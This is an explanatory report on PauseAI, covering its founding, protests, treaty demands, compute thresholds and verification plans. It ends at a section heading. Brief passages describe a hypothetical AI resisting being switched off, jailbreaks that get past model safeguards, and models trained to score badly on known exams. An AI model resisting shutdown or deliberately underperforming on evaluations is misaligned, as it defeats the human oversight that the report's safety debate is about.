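# PauseAI: how an international volunteer movement for an AI treaty was built and is run

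## What PauseAI is and how it began

PauseAI is an international volunteer movement. It asks governments to sign a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its volunteers hold protests, write to politicians and recruit more volunteers, mostly in national chapters. By its own count, PauseAI has an organized presence in more than 15 countries (da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, 2026).

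### Frontier training, existential risk and the idea of a pause

A language model such as GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, starts out as a very large set of random numbers, called "weights". To train it, engineers run thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and a program measures how far off the prediction was and shifts all the weights slightly to make the next one closer. After enough repetitions, the model can produce fluent prose, working computer code and much else. The engineers choose the data, the size of the model and the training procedure, but they do not write its abilities in by hand, and they find out what a new model can do largely by testing it after training. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier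 model in 2023 but no longer is.

Some researchers fear that this process will eventually produce a system that people cannot control. Existential risk, in this debate, means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The researchers' argument is roughly that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task, while nobody can yet tell from a model's weights what it will try to do. A system with an unintended goal, they argue, would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not reach the goal afterwards. If it were better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning, it might succeed in resisting.

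Meindertsma, a database engineer, has tended to emphasize the danger of hacking. He explained his reasoning in *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it safely?* (Greenberg, 2024), an episode of Greenberg's interview podcast. Attackers prize "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the developers have not yet discovered. Meindertsma put the price of one at about $100,000. If an AI system could find them for a few cents each, well-meaning people would use it to repair software and a few others would use it to break in. Repairs take weeks, so the attackers would have a head start. This danger comes from misuse, so it would exist even if the system did exactly what its users told it to. Meindertsma also worried about whether AI could be controlled, and cited jailbreaking as evidence. Users had found prompts that got virtually every released language model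 to do things its developers had tried to prevent. Jailbreaks are good evidence that safeguards were weak, but less direct evidence that a system might one day defy everyone, since a jailbroken model is still following somebody's instructions.

Greenberg also raised the common objection that intelligence is not one quantity. GPT-4 already knew more facts than any person but reasoned worse than most, so there may never be a single moment when AI becomes "smarter than humans". Meindertsma agreed about intelligence but kept his conclusion. He answered that what matters is whether some combination of abilities is dangerous, and that developers cannot predict before a training run which combination they will get. He thought the chance that the next run would produce a dangerous system already exceeded 1%, but he offered no calculation.

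Others shared his worry. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Next Web's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind current AI, also signed. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, mocked the statement as another case of technology leaders overpromising their product, and some critics said biased and false output was the more pressing problem.

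PauseAI's proposed pause would stop developers from training more powerful general-purpose systems. Models already in use would stay legal, and so would training smaller ones. Meindertsma gave Greenberg several reasons for governments to stop training rather than just controlling what companies release: thieves can copy the weights of an unreleased model, tests before release miss some abilities, and users later connect models to tools that give them abilities they lacked during testing.

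It is harder to say when a pause would end. Meindertsma said at the time that training could resume once developers could build "provably safe" systems, with a mathematical guarantee against the worst behaviour. Greenberg doubted that this could work even in principle, since a program that can find security holes for repair can also find them for attack. Meindertsma conceded the point. He did not know whether anyone could build such a system, or exactly how to define one. He argued instead that politicians can lift a pause whenever they choose, while nobody can take back a superhuman machine. That argument has force for someone who already thinks the next few systems could be that dangerous, but someone who thinks the danger is remote will mainly see the drawbacks of waiting with no end date.

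### The open letter of March 2023

The word "pause" entered the public debate in March 2023 through an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The institute suggested estimating a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it. The letter warned of risks ranging from machine-made propaganda and job losses to a loss of control over society, and it recommended more regulation, independent audits before training and the tracking of large pools of computing power. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

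The laboratories did not stop. Altman replied that the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Timnit Gebru, who researches the social harms of AI, was among those who called the letter sensationalist and said it distracted from harm AI was already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone, thought it asked for far too little and wanted an indefinite halt. A year later, the institute observed that the companies had instead put vast sums into infrastructure for larger models. Some observers credited the letter with creating new urgency inside governments.

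PauseAI took the word "pause" from the open letter but changed how long the pause would last and who would be responsible for it. In the press release for its Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) argued that governments must impose the pause because the companies are competing and none of them will give up its position voluntarily. It added that a single government has a similar reason not to go first, since other countries might carry on without it. PauseAI therefore called on governments to act together, beginning with an international summit on the risks of AI. The points about companies and single governments are ordinary reasoning about competition, and the months after the open letter bore out the one about companies. Joint action through a summit is more of a hope, because a summit would let governments negotiate but wouldn't give them a reason to agree.

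The same release said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI would mean the end of humanity, and asked readers whether they would board an aircraft if half its engineers thought it that likely to crash. The comparison is vivid, but it makes the researchers' estimate seem more reliable than it is, because aircraft engineers can draw on a long record of flights and failures, while AI researchers can only make a judgement about a machine nobody has built. Still, it was news to most people in 2023 that so many specialists would not rule out catastrophe.

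### Founding: Utrecht, Brussels and two other cities

Before PauseAI, Meindertsma had co-founded Argu, an online platform meant to involve people in public decisions, and was running Ontola, a Dutch software firm. He first became worried about AI through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For about seven years, he told Greenberg, he found the subject interesting but abstract, and saw it as somebody else's problem to fix. That changed with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Around the launch of GPT-4, he cried every few days for perhaps two months, an experience he later compared to grief after a dangerous diagnosis. He put his job on hold to campaign full time.

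He also thought there was very little time. In June, Khatsenkova (2023) quoted him in the Euronews report *Could AI lead us to extinction?* as seeing "a real chance that in the next couple of months" someone would invent a superintelligent machine. Nobody did, but the forecast probably helps to explain why he went straight to street protests.

The Brussels protest took place at midday on 23 May 2023, in front of the Microsoft Innovation Center in the Rue Montoyer. PauseAI said it had picked Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and the AI company Anthropic to build the most powerful systems. Meindertsma also recalled that Altman was going to speak there. Seven people came. Meindertsma had pitched the protest to a journalist beforehand as probably the first anti-AI protest in the world, and the two talked about AI safety for half an hour. Politico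 then ran an article about a "rag-tag group" trying to pause AI. Meindertsma thought the description fair, saying they were not professional protesters, just people worried about AI.

PauseAI's *About Us* page describes the Brussels protest as the movement's first public action, but an early PauseAI list of its protests includes two in the days before. One ran from 19 to 22 May outside the AI company Google DeepMind in London, and the other took place on 20 May at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. The London organizers announced theirs under the PauseAI name, hoped for up to 30 people, promised to stay within the law and pointed readers to the San Francisco and Brussels events. This seems to be the protest that a local newspaper report, Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, described almost two years later as the first PauseAI protest in Britain. Joseph Miller,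 who went on to lead PauseAI UK, and Alistair Stewart set up a table and a banner in King's Cross and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. Although PauseAI has one founder and one birthplace, people in three cities protested under its name or alongside it within the same week.

The volunteers coordinated through a server on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers and programmers. The Brussels announcement included instructions to sign up there, and newcomers could also find tasks on the server. Volunteers soon organized themselves into teams. On an early page of its website, PauseAI listed a team under Guido Reichstadter that helped people start local groups, a social media team run by Meindertsma, and others for the press and for welcoming new members. At the end of 2025, PauseAI still said that most of its coordination happened on Discord.

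Khatsenkova reported nearly 300 members in June 2023. In the interview with Greenberg, published in April 2024, Meindertsma said the Discord server had about 800 people. He dated the open letter to "about nine months ago", so the interview probably took place around the turn of the year. The two figures measure slightly different things, and neither shows how many people did any work.

### From small protests to Bletchley Park and OpenAI

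PauseAI lists protests in the summer of 2023 at the United Nations building in New York and Parliament Square in London in early June, then in Melbourne, on three more dates in London, and in the Netherlands in August. The protests were small. Meindertsma estimated that the largest before his interview had drawn perhaps 20 people, many of them software or AI engineers, and he wanted a broader mix of people. Passers-by were friendly. Journalists came to the first protests but then mostly stopped coming, because a group demanding a pause was no longer new. He concluded that protests should be a small part of the work and that PauseAI should put more effort into recruiting.

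In 2023 Meindertsma also co-wrote an article with Otto Barten arguing for a pause. Barten directed the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about existential risks, and he now sits on PauseAI's board.

On 21 October 2023 PauseAI organised a larger protest, in several countries on the same day. One invitation gave the number of countries as seven. Another, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, listed seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague and Melbourne. It may well have been the largest, since there had been few AI safety protests. Both invitations were posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, and according to one of them, PauseAI's supporters came mostly from that community for the time being. The same invitation included a long list of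 doubts about protesting. These included whether protest would make AI safety a partisan issue or use up goodwill that others needed for quiet influence in companies and ministries, and whether a pause could backfire if chips kept improving in the meantime and let developers leap ahead once it ended. The invitation left these questions open. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* (2023), a study of European campaigns against genetically modified crops, noted that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests work.

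Eleven days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. PauseAI had been asking for this kind of meeting since May, although there is no sign that the seven people in Brussels had brought it about. PauseAI's volunteers stood outside in the rain and could not get near the delegates. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described high metal fences and road blocks around the whole park. PauseAI (2023) appealed to politicians to work on legislation as if their lives depended on it, to companies to support a pause in principle, and to those with an invitation to put safety before economic growth. The governments inside signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm but was not binding. Meindertsma regarded it as a small first step. He wanted binding treaties, and cited as precedents the Montreal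 Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons.

On 12 February 2024 protesters gathered at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, partly because OpenAI had changed its usage policy, which had previously prohibited military uses of its models. Press coverage resumed, and PauseAI listed reports by Bloomberg, VentureBeat and ReadWrite. Three months later PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries ahead of the next summit, in Seoul, and TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) described a "small but growing" movement.

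### Who is who in 2026

PauseAI Global, a foundation under Dutch law with a board and a small paid staff, coordinates the movement. Maxime Fournes became its chief executive in December 2025, when Meindertsma handed over the leadership. Meindertsma chairs the board, which also includes Barten and Michiel van den Ingh. The national chapters set their own strategy and usually have their own website and legal entity. In January 2026 PauseAI named leaders for ten of them: Britain, Canada, Czechia, France, Germany, Kenya, Nigeria, Romania, Serbia and Sweden.

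PauseAI US is a legally separate American nonprofit with its own leadership, staff and funds. The shared name causes confusion, and PauseAI's website has added to it by listing Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, among the leaders of national chapters. Da Rui and Fournes, by contrast, begin their account of the movement by stating that they do not cover PauseAI US.

Outsiders often confuse four other groups with PauseAI and PauseAI US. Stop AI, which activists formed in California in 2024, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people in every area). Its members have accepted arrest for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, whereas PauseAI keeps its protests lawful. Stop the AI Race is a separate campaign, not a chapter of either organization. Pull the Plug is a British group that Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken,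 a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, it wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops, and it organized a London march with PauseAI in February 2026. ControlAI is a policy organization that briefs politicians and develops proposals for governing frontier AI, work that PauseAI does only as a secondary activity.

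## What PauseAI demands: a treaty that pauses frontier training

PauseAI sets out its demand on a web page titled "PauseAI Proposal", a short outline of a treaty that it has rewritten several times. In the versions dated 9 October 2024 (PauseAI, 2024) and 4 February 2025 (PauseAI, 2025), PauseAI makes the same core demand. It wants governments to set up an international agency, allow the training of powerful general-purpose systems only if someone can guarantee their safety, and keep models with dangerous abilities out of use. In an April 2026 revision, PauseAI named the agency the AI Safety Agency (PauseAI, 2026).

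PauseAI's demand is one of several similar proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a scholarly review of treaty proposals, cites PauseAI's 2024 text along with plans to cap computing power worldwide and to certify countries' AI rules.

### The agency and its powers

PauseAI models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. The agency PauseAI proposes would approve large training runs and the deployment of finished models, and would hold regular meetings on the state of safety research. Before approving a deployment, it would have testers try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming.

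The comparison with the IAEA makes the plan sound more modest than it is. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, but national regulators license them. PauseAI's agency would do the licensing itself, so it would have more power over an AI company than the IAEA has over a power station. The IAEA is also a poor model for enforcement, because when it finds a violation, its board can report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States or China can veto any penalty. PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 texts do not say what would happen to a country that broke the treaty or stayed outside it. In 2026, Da Rui and Fournes called for a "treaty with teeth" and a standing body to enforce it, but did not say how that body would do so.

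PauseAI proposes two thresholds for training. Developers would need the agency's approval for any run above the lower one, for which PauseAI gives the example of one billion parameters (essentially a model's weights). That is very low, since OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than write a passable paragraph, had 1.5 billion. The pause itself would apply above a much higher threshold, where the agency could approve a run only if the developer could guarantee safety. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Developers of smaller general-purpose models could continue, but they would often need approval first.

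No one could deploy a model until independent testers had checked it and found no dangerous capabilities. PauseAI expects the list of such capabilities to change over time and warns against relying on tests alone. By April 2026 it had also proposed that a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, and could object to the instructions or values its makers had given it. This addresses a danger that a safety test could easily miss, because a system that reliably obeys its owner could be technically safe and still leave everyone else at the owner's mercy. The passage on the veto gives no number for "sufficiently large", and countries would probably fight hard over it.

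PauseAI also wants governments to use ordinary law to ban training on copyrighted material and to hold developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems.

For the long term, PauseAI goes much further and asks governments to consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, and even progress in chip manufacturing. Its example of a breakthrough method is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, and PauseAI expects that a few thousand dollars, perhaps even a home computer, will one day be enough to train a potentially superintelligent model. Nobody could then enforce a pause by watching big data centres. In 2024 and 2025 PauseAI likened the restrictions to bans on illegal pornography. By 2026 it had switched to biosecurity, a better comparison because biologists already have some experience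 of holding back dangerous findings. If PauseAI is right about costs, a pause would have to become stricter the longer it lasted, and would reach universities and chipmakers as well as a handful of AI companies, which people who sign a petition for a pause probably don't expect.

PauseAI has also changed its mind about how countries should agree on a treaty. In 2024 it wanted a summit to produce one and every UN member state to sign. Four months later it observed that the summits had produced nothing binding and that ordinary treaty-making takes years. It now asked for a new, fast process that no single country could veto and that included both the United States and China. These conditions conflict, because if the treaty cannot work without the United States and China, either can block it by staying away, whatever the voting rules.

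Both texts also urged individual countries to pause immediately, above all the United States, or even California alone. Da Rui and Fournes have dropped that demand and want a binding treaty, never a unilateral pause, partly so that nobody can use PauseAI's own material to argue that the West would stop and China would win.

Existing diplomacy falls far short of these demands. As the French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding and had 21 signatories by June, but it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no moratorium. The United Nations opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, but the Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and its next session is in May 2027.

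### From "more powerful than GPT-4" to a score of 86%

In October 2024 PauseAI's main demand was still a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the same reference point used in the Future of Life Institute's open letter. PauseAI counted a model as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters, was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations), or was likely to be more capable than GPT-4.

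In February 2025 PauseAI changed its demand to a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems". It kept the limits on parameters and computation but replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. Da Rui and Fournes now speak of a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development" without giving a number.

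In practice, a developer would usually reach the limit on computation before the limit on parameters. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach 10²⁵ operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens, a small number by recent standards.

The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, and that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, which it released in the same month as PauseAI's revision. By these estimates, Grok-3 used 46 times PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ operations and GPT-4 used twice the limit. PauseAI set the limit for systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it would also have ruled out training GPT-4 itself, a minor inconsistency. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure,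 but developers who cross it take on extra duties, such as testing and reporting, and do not have to stop.

The exam threshold can cover models that fall below the other two limits. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit. V3 is below the limits on both parameters and computation, but DeepSeek reported an MMLU score of 88.5%, which is above the exam threshold.

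V3 also helps explain why a fixed reference model goes out of date. In early 2023, hardly any systems were "more powerful than GPT-4". Two years later several companies had trained better ones, at least one of them with a fraction of GPT-4's computation. A volunteer who still used the old wording would have had to explain why GPT-4 marked the limit of safety when developers had passed it without catastrophe. This seems the most likely reason for the change in the text, though PauseAI gave none. The change was partly cosmetic. OpenAI had reported an MMLU score of 86.4% for GPT-4, so removing the model's name left the threshold almost the same.

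Because the agency has to decide before a run starts, using a score would require it to forecast what the model will be able to do. Meindertsma had told Greenberg that developers cannot make such forecasts reliably. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known exam.

Daniel Tan raised a different objection on the Effective Altruism Forum. When PauseAI began, he wrote, companies improved their models mainly by training bigger ones, but they increasingly get better results by letting a finished model use more computation on each question. A limit on training would not restrict this. PauseAI's proposals cover part of the gap, since the agency would approve deployments as well as training, and PauseAI's long-term ideas include limits on publishing "runtime improvements". Tan also suggested that the growth of training had more or less paused by itself, but Grok-3 took over twenty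 times as much computation to train as GPT-4.

PauseAI words this demand inconsistently. The 2024 and 2025 proposals call for a pause on training, but PauseAI's *Theory of Change* page calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI *development*, the word da Rui and Fournes also use. Development could include research on getting more out of existing models. A halt that covered this research would answer Tan's objection but would be much harder to enforce.

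### Checking chips and data centres

PauseAI's plan for checking compliance is a list of methods that has hardly changed since 2024. Inspectors would visit data centres, AI developers and chip factories. Authorities would track where chips go, monitor electricity use, trace financial transactions and give insiders a reason to report violations. The chips themselves could transmit their location and activity. PauseAI thinks this is feasible because very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines needed to produce them, so there are few places to watch. The 2025 version of the plan refers readers to *Building the Pause Button* for more detail.

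Inspectors monitoring electricity use would probably miss a training run of 10²⁵ operations unless they already knew where to look. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A developer would therefore need about 3,200 H100s to reach 10²⁵ operations in three months. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw 4 or 5 megawatts, which is not unusual for an industrial site. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Grok-3's would need around 150,000 chips and 200 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide.

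For training runs near the limit, inspectors would therefore depend mostly on records of who bought which chips and on being able to find those chips again. Even then, PauseAI notes that new methods let developers spread a run over many smaller, less conspicuous sites. Lowering the limit to catch models like DeepSeek's V3 would make inspection even harder, because a run that uses a third of the computation needs only a third of the chips.

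Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, have drafted a much fuller agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) also sets limits in FLOP. It would verify them by tracking chips and checking what their owners use them for, and would prohibit dangerous research. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes a technical body that updates the limits as methods improve, and whose director could make emergency changes lasting up to thirty days. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would approve special inspections and decide unanimously.

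In 2024 and 2025, PauseAI did not say who could change the limits, how countries would vote or how inspectors would enter a site if the owner refused. A limit that nobody can update would become outdated, much as the GPT-4 wording did. Scher and colleagues believe their more detailed scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that new ways of developing AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

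Da Rui and Fournes leave most policy drafting to organizations such as MIRI and ControlAI, and say that with more money they would hire a policy director to make PauseAI's demands rigorous. This division of work is reasonable, but it means that a government could not sign PauseAI's own text.

### What would end the pause

PauseAI usually sets two conditions for ending the pause, safety and democratic control, and neither is easy to test. The agency would judge safety whenever a developer asked to start a run, but PauseAI offers no standard of proof beyond the word "guaranteed". It accepts that researchers may never learn to make these systems safe and says governments should then never allow the training, so the "temporary" pause could be permanent.

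PauseAI has also used other conditions for ending a pause. Before the Seoul summit of May 2024, it hoped for a treaty to pause development "until the risks are better understood", according to its *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*. This condition is far weaker, because researchers could meet it by discovering that the risks are high. Two years later, PauseAI's French chapter, Pause IA, wanted training to stop until the conditions for real control were in place, according to ChannelNews' *Pause IA salue la prise de conscience par le G7 des risques*. These differences seem to be more about drafting than policy, but negotiators would have to choose one condition.

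WeMove Europe, another campaign group, was clearer about who should judge safety. Its 2026 petition to the European Union, *L’IA doit être à notre service, pas à celui des milliardaires*, asks the EU to lead efforts to suspend the development of dangerous AI systems until the companies that build them have shown independent evaluators that the systems are safe. PauseAI's agency could work the same way, but PauseAI does not spell this out.

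Democratic control is vaguer than safety, and PauseAI has proposed more than one version of it. In May 2024 it called for a worldwide referendum on developing superhuman AI, as the French newspaper La Tribune reported. Its proposals of October 2024 and February 2025 did not include a referendum. The 2026 revision's veto for a coalition of countries would leave the decision to governments, which is easier to organize than a worldwide vote, though many of those governments are not democratic.

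In the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one commenter relayed a worry that AI companies could set up a sham self-regulation body and win it a seat on the panel that decides which research may proceed. The panel could then block everyone else's research while the companies continued their own, perhaps under the heading of safety research. PauseAI took the worry seriously and replied that its demand must be "tamper-evident", with strong drafting by allied policy organizations. That would help, but someone has to write the text first. Until PauseAI endorses a detailed one, its supporters have little to compare with a weak agreement that a government calls a pause.

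The French journalist Noyon (2026), writing from outside the movement, raised much the same difficulty in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?* ("An AI pause between what and what?"). He had begun to doubt his scepticism about talk of an AI apocalypse, but he still wanted to know how a pause would work in practice.

### "Pause" as a slogan

Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". Their goal is to prevent catastrophe, and they say they would support a better means if one appeared. They organize around the pause because they think a movement needs one clear, defensible demand and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies.

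PauseAI's protest in Paris in May 2024, the French chapter's first gathering, gives some support to the idea that a short demand lets people with different views protest together. Fewer than ten people came, but La Tribune found that some wanted controls on what AI can do, some wanted spending on data centres balanced by spending on research into AI ethics, and others simply wanted a pause. Their fears ranged from job losses to bioterrorism.

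Another commenter under da Rui and Fournes's article cited the American civil rights movement, arguing that political leaders knew whom to call to learn its demands and knew that meeting them would end the protests and win the movement's support. This is a good argument for a single demand, but it also requires the demand to be precise. A politician who called PauseAI today would quickly learn the general aim but would still have to ask about the threshold, the penalties and the conditions for ending the pause.

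Asking people to march for a pause while treating it as replaceable also creates some tension, because volunteers who joined for the pause might not follow the leaders if they came to prefer another policy. Da Rui and Fournes are at least open about this.

A commenter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, criticized the word but thought PauseAI well worth funding, and said that its French chapter had done public work that an organization like CeSIA would have found difficult. The commenter also agreed with the aim in substance, and would ideally like a pause of at least a couple of years, or at minimum the capacity to pause, but wrote that there were "much more palatable ways" to present this to policymakers.

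Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI Germany, asked whether that meant red lines, which are limits that governments agree in advance no AI system or developer may cross. In CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, a report on a survey of French opinion, large majorities across the political spectrum supported international red lines, compulsory independent audits and stronger legal liability for AI companies. But Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* cites polls in which nearly 70% of the public supported a pause and more than 60% favoured a treaty banning artificial general intelligence. The public seems willing to support either wording, but the commenter was talking about policymakers, who, unlike poll respondents, would have to defend the policy to their colleagues and to industry.

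There is less evidence about politicians, and it leans towards the critic. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, notes that many people do not see PauseAI's treaty as politically palatable, since human-level AI may still be a long way off and the technology can do a lot of good in the meantime. The Observatory instead proposes a treaty in which governments agree now to halt training later, if the danger gets close enough. Barten helps to lead both organizations, so this disagreement exists within PauseAI's own board. Da Rui and Fournes also report that Brando Benifei responded to a PauseAI conference in February 2026 by suggesting conditional restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. Benifei was one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act. They reasonably count his response as a success,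 but his suggestion was also conditional, and one example is little evidence about politicians in general.

PauseAI replied to the CeSIA commenter that policy organizations handle most of the contact with policymakers, and that it is happy to let them choose the words. It described its own role as building a large body of concerned citizens, who would be useful for red lines or an international agency as well as for a pause. This answer is incomplete because PauseAI also deals with politicians directly. By da Rui and Fournes's count, the German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and PauseAI's volunteers introduce themselves with a name that contains the slogan. The German chapter already seems to vary its wording to suit the audience. It published a statement, signed by 152 professors, asking the government to support red lines.

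The CeSIA commenter later wondered whether PauseAI's name was the problem. People said in surveys that they wanted to slow down or pause, yet the Future of Life Institute had won far more support for a statement on superintelligence than PauseAI had for a similar one. The commenter suggested that organizations might do better if they do not name themselves after their ultimate goal. PauseAI replied that collecting signatures is shallower work than getting people to organize. That is true, but it does not explain why people who agree with PauseAI might avoid being associated with it. The comparison is also weak evidence about the name, because the institute was already well known. A better test would present the same demand to policymakers under two different names, but neither side cited such a test.

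The word "pause" has spread well beyond PauseAI. WeMove Europe used it to introduce its petition in August 2026, and a month later Noyon remarked on how much talk there had been of pauses and coordinated slowdowns. Some audiences now know the idea before they hear from PauseAI, which increasingly has to explain which pause it means.

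## How chapters in many countries are meant to bring about a treaty

PauseAI's leaders believe that many politicians already find the case for controlling AI convincing but do nothing because no voters press them. If they are right, better briefings alone will not produce a treaty. Voters also need to organize around the issue visibly enough for politicians to count them. Da Rui and Fournes made this argument in their mid-2026 essay, the fullest account of what PauseAI's national chapters are for.

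### The politician who agrees and does nothing

The argument begins with an imagined member of the European Parliament. A policy expert briefs her well, and she more or less believes it. But acting on it would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and getting ahead of cautious colleagues. None of her constituents has written to her about AI, so she goes back to the subjects they do write about. In a second version, many constituents have been contacting her for six months and seem likely to remember the issue at the next election. The same briefing now gives her something she can defend in public.

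Their real example is Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who came to PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026. She agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, because asking for public support can also be a polite way to decline. Benifei suggested conditional restrictions after the same conference, without waiting for public support to build.

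In the discussion under the essay, a volunteer with PauseAI Australia described their first meeting with a politician's office, where a staff member said that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found this hard to believe because surveys had found that four-fifths of people were concerned about AI's negative effects. The volunteer later concluded that people can be worried about something without contacting anyone about it. This supports half of the argument, that public worry does not reach politicians by itself, but doesn't show how much politicians would do if it reached them.

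The CeSIA commenter thought surveys could already serve part of this purpose, at least with legislators and election candidates. But a survey can only show that people agree with a statement when asked. It gives little evidence of whether they would change their vote over it, which the imagined politician needs to know.

Da Rui and Fournes also think politicians stay quiet to protect their reputations. Fournes used to work in quantitative finance, where a fund manager keeps his clients if he loses money in a bad year for everyone, but not if he loses money alone. A politician who warns about AI too early similarly risks her reputation by standing alone, and a visible movement would reduce that risk. This is plausible, but support from respected scientists or a few senior colleagues could also protect her, so it is a weaker reason to build a mass movement than the argument about votes.

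PauseAI has not always explained political inaction this way. In May 2026, its *Theory of Change* page described the core problem in politics as a lack of information and of emotional insight into the danger. On that view, a good briefing would do much to solve the problem, whereas the briefing in the essay succeeds and changes nothing. The difference matters to a chapter with few volunteers, which has to choose between sending them to meet politicians and having them recruit more letter writers.

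### Five conditions for a pause

Da Rui and Fournes think an international pause requires five things:

1. a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
3. enough political will in several major-power governments to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that governments can put into effect;
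5. the ability to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI claims to supply the public mandate, the political will in major governments and the ability to respond to events. It leaves elite agreement and the framework mostly to experts and policy organizations. Da Rui and Fournes say in one place that PauseAI can "provide" these three conditions, but their wording elsewhere, that it "primarily enables" them, is more realistic.

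The chapters are meant to organize voters so that sympathetic politicians find it safer to act. Some governments would then start to treat AI safety as a matter of national interest or security. A government with enough standing, as Britain had when it hosted the Bletchley Park summit, would invite others to negotiate, and holding out would become harder as more countries adopted rules. At some point, a shocking event would bring in far more people than the movement normally has, which Mark and Paul Engler call a "moment of the whirlwind" in their 2016 book on nonviolent protest. Da Rui and Fournes expect this opening to be brief, so they want the organization in place before it comes.

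The plan is weakest where it relies on smaller countries to influence major powers. A chapter in Prague can put pressure on the Czech government, but da Rui and Fournes do not say what the United States or China would lose by ignoring a treaty that Czechia supported. The European Union could restrict access to its market, for example, but it would have to be ready for retaliation.

Historical precedent gives the argument only limited support. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They argue that a counterweight is necessary this time because companies and governments have much stronger reasons to press on with AI. Even if they are right, a counterweight may not be enough. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is perhaps a closer comparison, since the superpowers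 valued the weapons highly and people in many countries had protested against radioactive fallout for years. The treaty ended most of the fallout but left underground tests legal, and the superpowers went on developing new weapons.

### What PauseAI takes from Moyer and Tilly

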